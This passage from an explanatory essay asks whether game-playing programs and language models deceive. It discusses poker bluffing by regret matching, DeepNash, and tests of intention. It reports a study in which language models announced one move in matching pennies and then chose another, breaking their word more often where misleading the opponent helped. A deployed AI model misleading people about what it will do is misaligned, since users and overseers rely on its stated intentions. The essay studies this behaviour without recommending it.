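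*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), a study outside poker, found only weak signs of deceit in models' written reasoning. The models announced an action and were then free to choose a different one. Several broke their word more often in matching pennies, where misleading the opponent might help them, than in a comparison game. Four models produced written reasoning, and they wrote more before they broke their word. But after the researchers controlled for length, the evidence was mixed on whether words such as "mislead" and "trick" became more common.

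A written plan to mislead is therefore some evidence of intention, and better evidence than a betting record alone. The evidence would be stronger if changing the plan changed the bet, or if the model stopped bluffing when told that the opponent could see its cards.

### Two readings of a program's bluff

Regret matching produces false signals from a few running totals, which shows that such signals don't require an intention to mislead or a model of the opponent's beliefs. This doesn't settle whether they are deception.

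On one reading, the programs deceive without intending to, as fireflies do. Ann's total for betting weak hands rises only when Bob calls fewer than two bets in three, so bluffing stays in her strategy because it makes him fold. Biologists explain the predatory firefly's flash in a similar way, with natural selection in place of learning.

On the other reading, the program is only betting well, and deception is an observer's description of it. Everything it does follows from payoffs and probabilities. When two copies play each other, there is no victim, because Bob's side is also just a pair of totals and has no belief that could be false. This reading is harder to maintain when a person plays as Bob. The table of probabilities is the same, but each bluff now leaves that person three-quarters sure that the program has a strong hand when it doesn't.

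An intention to deceive might also belong to the people who built the program. Someone who sets out a decoy duck deceives the birds even if she goes home before they arrive. Perolat and colleagues expected DeepNash to bluff "in order to deceive its opponent", although they didn't choose the Scout's chase or know it would happen. But they trained the program to play well, not to mislead, so any intention they had to deceive was weaker than that of the person who set out the decoy.

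By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, the learning process bluffs for a purpose, but the finished strategy it produces does not. Suppose the rules changed so that Ann won the pot even when she checked a weak hand. If her program learned the game again from the start, it would stop bluffing after the first round, as if it had bluffed only to win the pot. A finished strategy that no longer learns, such as a printed table of Ann's odds, would still bluff with one weak hand in three.
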